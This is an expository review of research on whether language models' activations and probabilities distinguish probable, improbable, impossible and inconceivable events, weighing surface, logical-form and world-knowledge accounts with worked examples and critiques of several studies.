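# Surface and representational accounts of how language models process necessity and impossibility

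## Kinds of impossibility and the three accounts

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one. For each word in its input, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found a pattern in these numbers that separates sentences about impossible events from sentences about merely unlikely ones, but they disagree about what the pattern tracks. It may be a by-product of which words appear together in text, or it may reflect the logical structure of the sentence or a store of facts about what people, objects and processes can do. The dispute also bears on necessity, because something is necessary exactly when it is impossible for it to be otherwise.

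### Four ways to chill a drink

A sentence can describe someone chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire or yesterday. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 items of this kind, each with an everyday beginning and a choice of endings, to test whether people and language models tell the endings apart. The class that a described event falls into is called its modal category.

Cooling a drink with ice is *probable*, meaning possible in our world and common. Cooling it with snow is *improbable*, meaning possible but uncommon. Cooling it with fire is *impossible* because a law of nature rules it out, though one can imagine a world with other laws in which flames cool whatever they touch. Cooling it with yesterday is *inconceivable* because a day is not the kind of thing anyone could use to cool a drink, so there is nothing to assess in any world. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025),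 in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, define the four categories in the same way and look for them inside models.

An older notion from linguistics, the selectional restriction, describes what goes wrong with "yesterday". It is a requirement that a verb places on its arguments, for instance that whoever does the buying be animate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, Noam Chomsky built such requirements into grammar in 1965. Nouns carry features such as "+animate" or "+abstract", and "Sincerity admires the boy" fails because "admire" requires a "+animate" subject. Hu and colleagues contrast "The hamster lifted the refrigerator" with "The hamster entertained the refrigerator", a pair adapted from earlier work on reading. Neither event can happen, but the first is physically impossible because hamsters are weak and refrigerators heavy, while the second fails because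 "entertain" requires an animate object.

The boundary is less clear than this pair makes it look. Hebrew has a verb used only for picking grapes, and applying it to dates produces a category mistake, the philosophers' name for sentences like "The number two is blue". If a selectional restriction explains this mistake, the language needs a feature for being a grape. Hu and colleagues raise the same worry about English. "To mail" takes only mailable things and "to inflate" only inflatable ones, and knowing which things those are seems a lot like knowing about the world. They code one of their items, washing your hair with a rainbow, as impossible, but grant that it might equally violate the verb's requirement for a liquid. When people sorted the items differently from the intended labels, they mostly chose a neighbouring category.

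### Contradiction and necessity

A *contradiction* cannot be true because of its logical form or the meanings of its words, whatever the laws of nature. Examples are "This animal is a cow and not a cow" and "Some bachelor is married". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) compares the claim that bachelors cannot be married with the claim that nothing can travel faster than light. Both use "can" in the negative, but the first is true because of what "bachelor" means and the second because of a law of nature.

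Hu and colleagues class the cow that is not a cow as inconceivable, since it too defeats the imagination. One reason to separate contradictions from category mistakes is that negating a contradiction produces an unremarkable truth, while negating a category mistake generally doesn't. "No animal is both a cow and not a cow" is plainly true, but "The number two isn't blue" is about as odd as "The number two is blue".

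Negation is also what ties impossibility to necessity. Write □p for "necessarily p" and ◇p for "possibly p". Then

$$\Box p \leftrightarrow \neg\Diamond\neg p$$

or in words, p is necessary exactly when not-p is impossible. Philosophers usually spell this out with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A necessary claim holds in all of them, a possible claim in at least one. Let p be "No one chills a drink using fire". If we consider only worlds that share our laws of nature, not-p holds in none of them and p is necessary. If we let in worlds with other laws, not-p holds in some and p loses its necessity, whereas "No bachelor is married" keeps it. A claim of necessity is therefore always relative to a range of possibilities under consideration, and "impossible" in the duality shifts with that range. In the name of the modal category the range is fixed: worlds with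 our laws.

Whether the duality makes the negations of inconceivable sentences necessary truths depends on a philosophical dispute. If "Someone chilled a drink using yesterday" has no truth value, its negation has none either, and so is not a necessary truth. W. V. Quine and Arthur Prior resisted the idea that such sentences are meaningless. If the sentences are instead false in every world, their negations are necessary.

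The equivalence is a theorem of logic and doesn't guarantee anything about how a model behaves. A model could react strongly to "Someone chilled a drink using fire" while treating "No one has ever chilled a drink using fire" as just another negative sentence. Experiments that use only descriptions of events in the four categories therefore give no direct evidence about how models process necessity.

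### What researchers measure

The simplest measurement is *string probability*, the probability a model gives a whole sentence. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that reads from left to right gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it, and the probability of the sentence is the product. Since products of many small numbers become unmanageable, researchers add logarithms instead:

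$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "chilling a drink using" the probabilities 0.001, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. Their product is 10⁻⁷, which has a natural logarithm of −16.1. Each ending then adds its own log probability to this number.

| Ending | Probability of ending | Probability of phrase | Log probability of phrase |
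|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | −17.3 |
| snow | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20.0 |
| fire | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | −23.0 |
| yesterday | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹² | −27.6 |

This imaginary model ranks the four phrases as Lepori and colleagues expect, with probable events scoring highest, then improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. All four phrases have the same beginning, which cancels out, so only the endings affect the order.

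Such comparisons can mislead when the endings differ in length. An ending of three tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a total log probability of −6.9, the same as "fire", even though each token was fairly predictable. Hu and colleagues therefore average the log probability over the tokens of the ending. They report this average with the sign reversed, as *surprisal*, so that a high value marks an unexpected ending.

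The effect of word identity is harder to control for. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". If scores depended mainly on the event described, the two versions' scores would be weakly or negatively correlated. People's plausibility ratings for these animate–inanimate sentences had a correlation of −0.29 between versions, but the scores of all five models correlated positively, at between 0.57 and 0.95 depending on the model and the type of sentence. Much of a model's score therefore depends on which words a sentence contains, regardless of their roles. For this reason, researchers rely on *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, since comparing within a pair removes much of what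 the shared words contribute.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation*. The large version of BERT, one of the models Kauf and colleagues studied, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token at each layer. In a left-to-right model, only the last token's activation can reflect the whole sentence, so Lepori and colleagues take activations from the final full stop, one layer at a time.

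A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off these vectors. Kauf and colleagues used logistic regression, which learns a weight for every number in the activation h, adds up the weighted numbers, and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{plausible} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. They trained a separate probe for each layer and tested it on sentences outside the training set, keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split. Lepori and colleagues average the differences between paired activations instead of training a classifier, and call the resulting direction a modal difference vector.

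A successful probe shows that the activations carry information that correlates with the label, but that information may not be about plausibility. In the teacher-and-laptop sentences, the plausible version typically begins with a person and the implausible one with a thing, so a probe could do very well using only the animacy of the first noun. Kauf and colleagues checked for this sort of shortcut by training probes on active sentences and testing them on passive ones, where the implausible version begins with the person ("The teacher was bought by the laptop"). A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

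### Three hypotheses about the signal

On the *surface account*, the signal reflects which words a sentence contains, how frequent they are and how strongly they are associated with each other. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) suggest that models may base their predictions on typicality and semantic relatedness "rather than actual world knowledge". Semantic relatedness is how strongly a word is associated with the topic of its context. Brakes are more closely related to cars than explorers are, so if the signal depends on relatedness, "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" should look more possible than "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". More generally, the signal should change with the wording even when the event described stays the same.

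Of the two cues Michaelov and colleagues name, typicality and relatedness, only relatedness fits the surface account well. They measure typicality by human ratings of how plausible an event is, so a signal that tracked those ratings would track something about the world.

The *logical-form account* holds that the signal reflects structure: negation, inconsistency, and modal words such as "must" and "cannot". It predicts that a contradiction will register even when the nouns are made up, as in "The dax is a fep and is not a fep", and that adding or removing a "not" will matter more than changing the topic. Form alone cannot separate "chilling a drink using ice" from "chilling a drink using fire", because the two phrases have the same form. The account handles the inconceivable better if types count as part of logical form. Hu and colleagues compare the inconceivable to a type error in programming,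 as when a square-root function that expects a number rejects the word "dog". "Yesterday" would then be an input of the wrong type. A defender of the logical-form account could claim that it explains contradictions and the inconceivable, but concede that another account must explain the difference between snow and fire.

The *world-knowledge account* applies most naturally to that line. It holds that the signal reflects stored regularities about what things can do, such as that fire heats, leaves are too soft to smash a pumpkin, and laptops have no money. If the model encodes regularities like these, the signal should persist when the wording changes but the event doesn't, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The instructor purchased the computer". It should also carry over from one kind of law to another. Lepori and colleagues test this by applying directions derived from violations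 of physical law to violations of biological law, such as someone about to be born with two wings.

The logical-form and world-knowledge accounts are both *representational*, meaning they hold that the model encodes a property of what the sentence says, beyond its wording. More than one account can be partly right about the same signal. When Kauf and colleagues fitted a regression to the sentence scores, plausibility had an effect in every model, and so did at least three surface features from a list that included word frequency, sentence length and grammatical voice.

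### Tracking and learning

What the signal tracks is a separate question from how the model learned it. The models in these studies learned from text whichever account is correct, so the origin of the signal cannot decide between the accounts. Arguing that the surface account must be true because a model trained only on text has only word statistics to go on confuses the two questions.

Language models may acquire world knowledge by learning word statistics. People write about things that happen, and Kauf and colleagues point out that knowing how events go helps in predicting words. In "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy ___", human readers expect "hair" more than "car" because shampoo and washing together call up a familiar kind of event. A model that has to fill millions of such gaps would do better if it encoded how washing works, and the text contains enough regularities for it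 to start learning this.

Hu and colleagues have evidence that prediction from text can go beyond counting. One model they tested uses only counts of word sequences from a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the corpus and checks how often the ending follows it. After they controlled for how common the endings were, its scores showed no reliable difference between probable and improbable endings, improbable and impossible ones, or impossible and inconceivable ones. Five neural networks separated all of these pairs, and so did a sixth, OLMo, by the end of its training on the same corpus. So the networks do not work by looking up exact phrases. This rules out only the crudest surface account, because a network can also pick up links between topics, such as the one between "brake" and "parking ticket", which a count of exact sequences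 will usually miss.

Text is also an imperfect guide to what can happen in the world. People tend to report what is surprising and leave the ordinary unsaid, a tendency known as reporting bias, and they also write fiction. After "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", the word "dragon" is extremely likely, although dragons don't exist. In such cases, a signal that tracks what people write differs from one that tracks what can happen, and experiments can distinguish the two signals only where they differ.

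### One sentence under two labels

Published studies use "impossible" to mean different things and sometimes classify the same sentence differently, which makes their results harder to compare.

| Study | Example | What goes wrong | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauf and colleagues | The laptop bought the teacher | a buyer must be animate | impossible |
| Michaelov and colleagues | The cure for the disease was discovered by the stamp | a discoverer must be animate | impossible |
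| Lepori and colleagues | The laptop bought the teacher | a buyer must be animate | inconceivable |
| Hu and colleagues | baking a cake inside a freezer | physical law | impossible |
| Hu and colleagues | baking a cake inside a sigh | a container must be concrete | inconceivable |

Both choices about the laptop have some support. Michaelov and colleagues argue that an animacy violation, taken literally, refers to an impossible state of affairs. Lepori and colleagues class every breach of a selectional restriction as inconceivable. Philosophers have not settled how to treat such category mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists defenders of the views that they are ungrammatical, that they are grammatical but meaningless, and that they have a meaning but no truth value.

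The laptop is arguably a borderline case. A cartoon could feature a laptop that has a bank account and hires staff, and Kauf and colleagues call the event impossible only "in the absence of contextual information". It is harder to imagine a cartoon in which someone bakes a cake inside a sigh. Models may also treat these two kinds of violation, of animacy and of concreteness, differently. In models with fewer than two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), Lepori and colleagues found no single direction that reliably covered both, though larger models did better.

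The meaning of a result depends on how the sentences are labelled. Kauf and colleagues report that their five models preferred the possible event to the impossible one in 93 to 98 per cent of pairs, against 74 to 84 per cent when the alternative was merely unlikely. But by the classification of Lepori and colleagues, the same dataset contains probable, improbable and inconceivable sentences and no impossible ones. The higher figures therefore concern the distinction between inconceivable sentences and the rest. On Lepori and colleagues' evidence, this distinction is the coarsest, the first to appear during training and the one that the smallest models can make. The figures are not evidence that models can identify impossible events, such as fire chilling a drink.

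Michaelov and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones, and Hu and colleagues conclude that they do. Both findings can be correct because the studies use different kinds of "impossible" sentences. The first study uses animacy violations, some with a word chosen to fit the topic, while the second uses mostly breaches of physical law, without words chosen in this way. Lepori and colleagues, who reuse the English sentences from the first study, would not call them impossible.

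## How a direction for impossibility is found in activations

Michaelov and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both compared the probabilities that models give to words, but they reached opposite conclusions. Lepori and colleagues doubted that these probabilities were the right thing to compare, because they depend on much besides the event described. A model's activations might therefore separate impossible events from improbable ones even where its probabilities don't. Kauf and colleagues had already provided some evidence for this by finding that plausibility is an organising dimension of models' internal representations, though their sentences include no events that break a law of nature. The paper by Lepori and colleagues, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, covers all four modal categories, and its main result is what the three accounts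 try to explain.

### From sentence pairs to a vector

Lepori and colleagues start from the items that Hu and colleagues wrote. To contrast impossible with probable events, they take pairs such as "Someone chilled a drink using fire" and "Someone chilled a drink using ice". They run the model on each sentence separately and record the activation at the final full stop, at some chosen layer. Call the two activations r⁺ and r⁻. They subtract one from the other, do the same for every pair, and average the results:

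$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r^+_j - r^-_j\right)$$

The average is the modal difference vector for that pair of categories.

Subtraction removes much of what the two sentences share, such as the drink and the chilling. It leaves whatever distinguishes fire from ice at the end of this sentence, and most of that, such as fire's brightness and danger, has nothing to do with possibility. Averaging over many pairs is supposed to remove these unrelated differences. Soup differs from steel in other ways than fire differs from ice, so the differences point in many directions and largely cancel. If they are independent, averaging 70 of them shrinks them to about an eighth of their size (one over the square root of 70), while a component present in every pair keeps its full strength.

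But averaging preserves any difference that the pairs have in common. If the impossible ending always breaks a law of nature and is also nearly always less associated with the rest of the sentence, the vector will contain both differences, and the procedure cannot separate them.

A little algebra shows what kind of object the vector is. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the vector is simply the mean activation for one category minus the mean activation for the other. Write μ for these means. Then at any one layer

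$$\mu_{\text{imposs}} - \mu_{\text{prob}} = (\mu_{\text{imposs}} - \mu_{\text{improb}}) + (\mu_{\text{improb}} - \mu_{\text{prob}})$$

provided the same items supply all the means. Four categories give six possible contrasts, and Lepori and colleagues compute a vector for each, but at a single layer three of the vectors fix the other three. (They choose the layer separately for each contrast, so in practice the six need not add up in this way.) It also follows that "a direction for impossibility" is loose talk. The method gives no vector for impossibility by itself, only vectors for impossible events as opposed to probable, improbable or inconceivable ones.

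To classify a new pair of sentences, the researchers take the dot product of each sentence's activation with the vector, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. They assign the sentence with the larger dot product to the category that came first in the subtraction.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers each, and that these three pairs, with invented values, were all the data:

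| Beginning | Impossible ending | Probable ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone chilled a drink using | fire (5, 2) | ice (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Someone built a bridge out of | soup (3, 6) | steel (1, 7) | (2, −1) |
| Someone baked a cake inside | a freezer (6, 4) | an oven (3, 1) | (3, 3) |

The differences average to (3, 1). The first number is higher for the impossible ending in all three pairs, while the second is higher in two pairs and lower in the other, so the average vector has a larger first number.

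In a new pair, "Someone is about to clean a cloud" is at (4, 3) and "Someone is about to clean a car" is at (2, 6). The cloud sentence scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 15 and the car sentence scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 12, so the method correctly picks the cloud sentence as the impossible one. In another pair, "stay awake for 5 years" is at (2, 2) and scores 8, while "stay awake for 5 hours" is at (1, 6) and scores 9, so the method wrongly picks "5 hours" as the impossible one.

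Cleaning a car scored 12 here and staying awake for five years scored 8, so an ordinary event outscored an impossible one from another pair. That doesn't count as an error, because the method only compares the two sentences in a pair and has no cut-off for impossibility. The accuracies below are therefore for forced choices between two sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

### Choosing the layer

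The vector depends on the layer, and the best layer isn't known in advance. Lepori and colleagues choose a layer by five-fold cross-validation. With 70 pairs, this means splitting them into five groups of 14, computing the vector from 56 pairs and using it to classify the other 14. They do this five times, leaving out a different group each time, so every pair is classified by a vector computed without it. They repeat this at every layer and keep the layer with the highest accuracy, or the median layer if several tie. Then they recompute the vector from all the pairs.

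Picking the best layer slightly inflates the score. A direction that carried no information would score about 50 per cent on 70 pairs, give or take 6 points, and the best of 30 such scores could reach 60 per cent by chance. Tests on other datasets don't have this problem, because the layer and the vector are fixed before the new sentences are tested.

### Models, baselines and accuracies

The study covers eleven models with openly available weights. Four are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The other seven are newer: Llama 3.2 from Meta with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Gemma 2 from Google with 2 and 9 billion, and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI with 1, 7 and 13 billion.

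Lepori and colleagues compare the vectors with other ways of sorting the same pairs. One is string probability, which is correct when the sentence from the more ordinary category gets the higher probability. Another uses principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They compute the first three at each layer from Wikipedia sentences and use cross-validation to select the component that sorts the pairs best. If a principal component did as well as the modal difference vector, the distinction between categories would just reflect one of the main ways in which sentences differ in general. They also apply the same selection to random vectors to measure how well a vector can sort the pairs by chance.

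In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the modal difference vectors matched or beat string probability on every contrast that the new datasets allow, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat the principal components and the random vectors.

The margin over string probability may be partly due to how the researchers calculated string probability. They sum the log probabilities of all the tokens, whereas Hu and colleagues average them, so when the two endings in a pair differ in length, the baseline will sometimes make mistakes that have nothing to do with the event. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

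Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, the press announcement of the study, puts the accuracy at roughly 85 per cent even for the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible events. The paper does not give this number and shows its accuracies only as bars and curves on charts, so the 85 per cent is at best someone's reading of a chart or of unpublished results. It is also unclear whether the number is the cross-validated accuracy on the items of Hu and colleagues or the accuracy on new sentences. In both cases, a figure for improbable against impossible events rests on a single dataset, since only one of the new datasets contains impossible events.

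The 85 per cent figure is the share of sentence pairs that a model orders correctly, and the share of single sentences it would sort correctly is probably lower. Suppose the scores of improbable and impossible sentences follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means are d standard deviations apart. The chance of correctly ordering two unrelated sentences, one from each category, is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 0.85 gives d ≈ 1.47. With equal numbers from both categories and the best possible cut-off, the share of single sentences sorted correctly is then Φ(d/2), or about 77 per cent. But the sentences in these pairs share a beginning, which makes them easier to order than unrelated sentences, so the share for single sentences would probably be lower still.

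Lepori and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence on whether the models use these directions when they predict words. They added the vectors to activations in two of the models while those models were writing.

### The break at two billion parameters

In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the vectors do worse on every contrast than in larger models, and string probability is better than the vectors at separating probable from inconceivable sentences. Brown University describes the vectors as starting to emerge above this size, which is a stronger claim than any in the paper. The smaller models do have usable directions on the original items, especially for telling inconceivable sentences from the rest, but these directions don't carry over reliably to new kinds of sentence.

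Some of the apparent effect of size may come from the models' age and training data. Six of the eleven models fall below the threshold, and four of those six are GPT-2 models, which are older and were trained on far less text than the others. The paper's smallest size group, under a billion parameters, contains only GPT-2 models. The small Llama and OLMo models are recent, so they could help separate these effects, but the paper averages their scores with those of GPT-2. Comparing the OLMo models at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters would best isolate the effect of size.

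### The order in which the distinctions appear

Lepori and colleagues also test when each distinction emerges. They repeat the cross-validation at successive points in the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, at each layer of the five larger models, and across all eleven models grouped by size. In all three analyses, inconceivable sentences separate from the others first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

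Part of this order would appear with almost any graded quantity. If sentences lie on a single scale from commonplace to absurd, the gap between probable and impossible is the sum of the gaps between probable and improbable and between improbable and impossible. It is therefore larger than either, and larger gaps are easier to detect. This holds whether the scale measures conformity to the laws of nature or how well the words go together. Hu and colleagues found the same order over training in surprisal, without looking at activations.

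Explaining the early separation of inconceivable sentences requires one further assumption, that the step from impossible to inconceivable is large. Lepori and colleagues suggest that models may pick up statistical signs of broken selectional restrictions. People write about things being inside freezers and ovens, but hardly ever about things being inside a sigh. This explanation is close to the surface account, although Lepori and colleagues do not hold that account of the finding as a whole.

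Hu and colleagues found no substantial change in surprisal with the number of parameters, while Lepori and colleagues found that the vectors improve in larger models. This is some reason to think that the vectors don't just re-encode string probability, though the two studies tested different sets of models and GPT-2 complicates the comparison.

Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones, though they improve with age. The parallel is suggestive, but the distinction may simply be subtle and hard for any learner.

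All of this work on development uses the items of Hu and colleagues, in which the impossible events break physical laws. The distinction between improbable and impossible events emerges last on these items, but nobody has checked whether this holds for other kinds of impossibility.

### How far the vectors carry over

Lepori and colleagues also apply the vectors to three other datasets, because vectors that worked only on the sentences they came from could be tracking something peculiar to those sentences. The first dataset is from Kauf and colleagues and includes the teacher-and-laptop pair. The second is from Vega-Mendoza and colleagues (2021), who wrote sentences such as "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and replaced "traveler" with "microscope". Goulding and colleagues (2024) wrote the third for a study of how children and adults judge possibility, with events such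 as being born with two wings, cleaning a cloud and staying awake for five years.

The datasets do not cover the six contrasts equally:

| Contrast | New datasets that contain both categories |
|---|---|
| Probable and improbable | Goulding, Vega-Mendoza, Kauf |
| Probable and inconceivable | Vega-Mendoza, Kauf |
| Improbable and inconceivable | Vega-Mendoza, Kauf |
| Probable and impossible | Goulding |
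| Improbable and impossible | Goulding |
| Impossible and inconceivable | none |

The evidence is strongest for inconceivable sentences. In Hu and colleagues' items, the inconceivable endings put abstract things, such as a sigh or yesterday, where concrete ones belong, so a vector made from these pairs might mainly detect abstract nouns. But "The laptop bought the teacher" contains no abstract noun and uses the same words as its probable partner. When the larger models' vectors get such pairs right, they must reflect something that violations of concreteness and animacy share. The vectors also work on pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on word cues, though none of these pairs includes an impossible event. In the smaller models, the probable–inconceivable vector transfers poorly and may mostly detect abstract nouns.

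The evidence on impossible events comes entirely from the sentences of Goulding and colleagues. These sentences are a fair test of whether the vector tracks more than facts about heat and solid objects. The vector comes from violations of physical law, and if it tracked only those facts, it should not be able to sort sentences about wings and sleep. In the larger models, it can.

Because the two datasets share a format, the test does not rule out that the vector measures how badly a sentence's ending fits the words before it. In the examples that Lepori and colleagues quote, the sentences begin with "Someone" and the ending makes the event impossible. The researchers take the activation at the full stop, right after that ending. A vector that measured bad fit would carry over from one dataset to the other, whatever made the fit bad. The sentences of Kauf and colleagues would help test this,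 since they change the order of the words instead of the last word, but they contain no events that are impossible in Lepori and colleagues' sense.

The vector separating impossible from inconceivable events has been tested only by cross-validation on the original items, so it is unknown whether it generalises. In those items, the impossible events have concrete endings, such as "fire" and "freezer", while the inconceivable ones have abstract endings, such as "yesterday" and "sigh". The vector could therefore represent only concreteness, and its scores do correlate with how easily people can picture a sentence. Testing this would require pairs in which both endings are concrete but only one is inconceivable.

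Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Researchers could make the improbable–impossible vector from the sentences of Goulding and colleagues and test it on those of Hu and colleagues, reversing the direction of transfer. Lepori and colleagues propose testing a controlled set of sentences that break different physical principles to see which violations a model's vectors classify as impossible.

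### Newer and larger models

No one appears to have published a direct replication. The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, while Brown University mentions current models with over a trillion. Since the vectors improved with model size in the range tested, they would probably work at least as well in bigger models, but this is an extrapolation.

The closest thing to a follow-up is Lee (2026), *When Language Describes the Impossible*, which tested Gemma 3 4B, a model from the generation after Gemma 2, on contradictions and paradoxes instead of events. Lee wrote 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a plane figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, or the sentence "This sentence is false". Each case had a standard statement, three rewordings and a coherent control, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle". The model had to label each prompt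 as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and Lee recorded the activation at the last token before the answer.

Lee then trained a logistic probe at each layer to separate the coherent statements from the others. Only 17 of the 85 statements were coherent, so a probe that never labelled a statement coherent would be right 80 per cent of the time. Lee therefore reports *balanced accuracy*, which averages the success rates for the two classes and gives such a probe 50 per cent. Lee kept all five versions of a case on the same side of each split, so the probe was never tested on rewordings of its training statements. Balanced accuracy was 0.50 at the input, rose to 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18 of 34. A classifier that used only the number of tokens reached 0.54, and classifiers that used only words or strings of characters reached at most 0.52. When Lee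 shuffled the labels within each case, a peak as high as the real one was rare, and the result remained significant after correction for the number of layers tested (P = 0.018).

Lepori and colleagues did not include word-based classifiers like these among their baselines. The classifiers make it less likely that the probe was relying on vocabulary, but they don't remove a flaw in the design that Lee acknowledges. The coherent statements were exactly the controls, so the probe may have learned something about how the controls were written. The model's own answers were also poor. It labeled 58 of the 85 prompts as paradoxes, when only 32 were, including half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. It seems to have detected that a statement was odd more readily than it identified what was odd about it. Lee does not claim to have found a representation of impossibility, and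 the study can't confirm the result of Lepori and colleagues, because it tests another kind of impossibility by another method. It does suggest that, in a newer model, information about a statement's coherence is missing from the input and builds up over the middle layers.

### What each account makes of the finding

Almost all of these findings are compatible with the surface account, because the vectors could reflect how strongly words are associated. Sentence frequency alone is an unlikely explanation, because Hu and colleagues estimate that their sentences are about equally common in large collections of text whichever category they belong to. But equally rare sentences can differ in how strongly their words are associated, and a vector averaged over pairs would pick up any regular difference in association. The modal difference vectors could outperform string probability for this reason,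 since string probability mixes association with word frequency, length and everything else that affects prediction, and a vector that isolated association could easily do better. The study has no baseline that measures association directly, say by how close the ending is in topic to the rest of the sentence. If the vectors sorted improbable and impossible events much better than a baseline like that, association could not be the whole explanation.

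The finding offers little support for the logical-form account. Replacing "snow" with "fire" doesn't change a sentence's logical form, so one of the rival accounts must explain the vector that separates improbable from impossible sentences. The logical-form account could explain the vectors for inconceivable sentences if the larger models respond to any word of the wrong type, whether the mismatch is in concreteness or animacy. But the world-knowledge account could explain the same result, because knowing what a laptop is includes knowing that laptops don't go shopping. The categories tested don't include sentences that would favour the logical-form account, such as explicit contradictions or a sentence paired with its negation.

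Lepori and colleagues also leave necessity out of their four categories, although they introduce modal categories in terms of whether a statement could, could not or must be true. One could apply the vector to "No one has ever chilled a drink using fire", which must be true given our laws of nature, and compare it with "No one has ever chilled a drink using snow", which is merely false.

Lepori favours the world-knowledge account. In the announcement, he says there is "some evidence" that models have encoded something like the causal constraints of the real world. The transfer from physical to biological impossibility fits this account well. The surface account could also explain the transfer, because "using fire" and being born with two wings both fit badly with what comes before them. Deciding between the accounts requires pairs in which the impossible ending fits the topic better than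 the improbable one. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues built such pairs, but with inconceivable sentences instead of impossible ones.

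## The case that models respond to word cues

A word that makes an event impossible is usually an odd word for its sentence. People who write about cold drinks seldom mention fire, and hardly anyone writes "using yesterday". A model could therefore tell impossible events from possible ones from how well the last word fits the words before it, without encoding anything about heat or time.

A word that makes a sentence describe something impossible may also be rare in text, unrelated to the topic, or atypical, meaning that it names something that seldom plays that part in such an event. These properties tend to occur together, and each helps a model predict the next word. On the most plausible version of the surface account, models learn them for that reason, and researchers mistake the models' response to them for a signal about impossibility. Models could still do well on most tests under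 this version, because these cues would give the right answer for nearly every ordinary sentence.

Relatedness affects prediction even when endings don't differ in how possible they are. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment by Metusalem and colleagues (2012) in which someone visits an art museum and gets in "after waiting in a long", followed by "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". The last two endings are equally absurd, but readers expect "painting" more than "toothbrush", and later work found the same preference in language models.

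Most earlier tests of models could not separate possibility from these cues, because the possible sentence was also the typical one. A study by Jones and colleagues (2022) was an exception. In one story it used, a camper without a pillow fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are an unusual stuffing but would work, while water would not. GPT-3 preferred the workable option on average, but the older models BERT and RoBERTa did not consistently prefer it. The psychologists who wrote the stories had balanced the two options for relatedness, so that cue favored neither option.

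### Turning relatedness against possibility

Michaelov and colleagues looked for sentences in which the cue does mislead. They found them in the materials of Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, who gave each beginning five endings:

| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" | Could it happen? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
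| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The last two endings are animacy violations, which the study calls impossible and which count as inconceivable in the four-category scheme. For Mandarin, the researchers took sentences from Chow and Phillips (2013) in which the verb changes instead of the noun, so that a student solved, hung, baffled or restrained the maths problem. Each English comparison has 154 pairs and each Mandarin comparison has 57. A model is correct when it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

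They tested only base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to answer questions, because they wanted to know what goes into the predictions themselves. The paper's text counts 35 models, though its table of English scores lists 40, of which 25 also took the Mandarin test. Averaging the scores in those tables gives the following accuracies:

| Possible ending | Violation | Ending related to the topic | English mean | English range | Mandarin mean |
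|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | possible one | 99% | 96–100% | 92% |
| patient | stamp | possible one | 95% | 87–99% | not tested |
| doctor | medication | both | 93% | 86–98% | 81% |
| guest | stamp | neither | 78% | 68–85% | 55% |
| patient | medication | both | 75% | 69–79% | not tested |
| guest | medication | violation | 32% | 17–43% | 34% |

In the bottom row, the models choose the nonsensical sentence about two times in three. For example, they prefer the sentence in which a brake gives a car a parking ticket over the one in which an explorer does. No English model reaches 50 per cent accuracy, and only one Mandarin score does.

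The results in the middle of the table are less favourable to the surface account. Relatedness should help little when both endings are related to the topic or neither is. The English models still choose the possible sentence about three times in four in these cases, so something other than relatedness must produce that preference.

Converting the accuracies to odds allows a rough comparison of the two influences. For the atypical endings with relatedness balanced, the models are right about 3.2 times for every error. This rises to about 21 when only the possible ending is related and falls to about 0.5 when only the violation is related. Relatedness therefore changes the odds by a factor of between six and seven in either direction, while all the other differences between "guest" and "stamp" together change them by a factor of about three. A model can be sensitive to the violation and still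 choose the wrong sentence, because relatedness has a larger effect.

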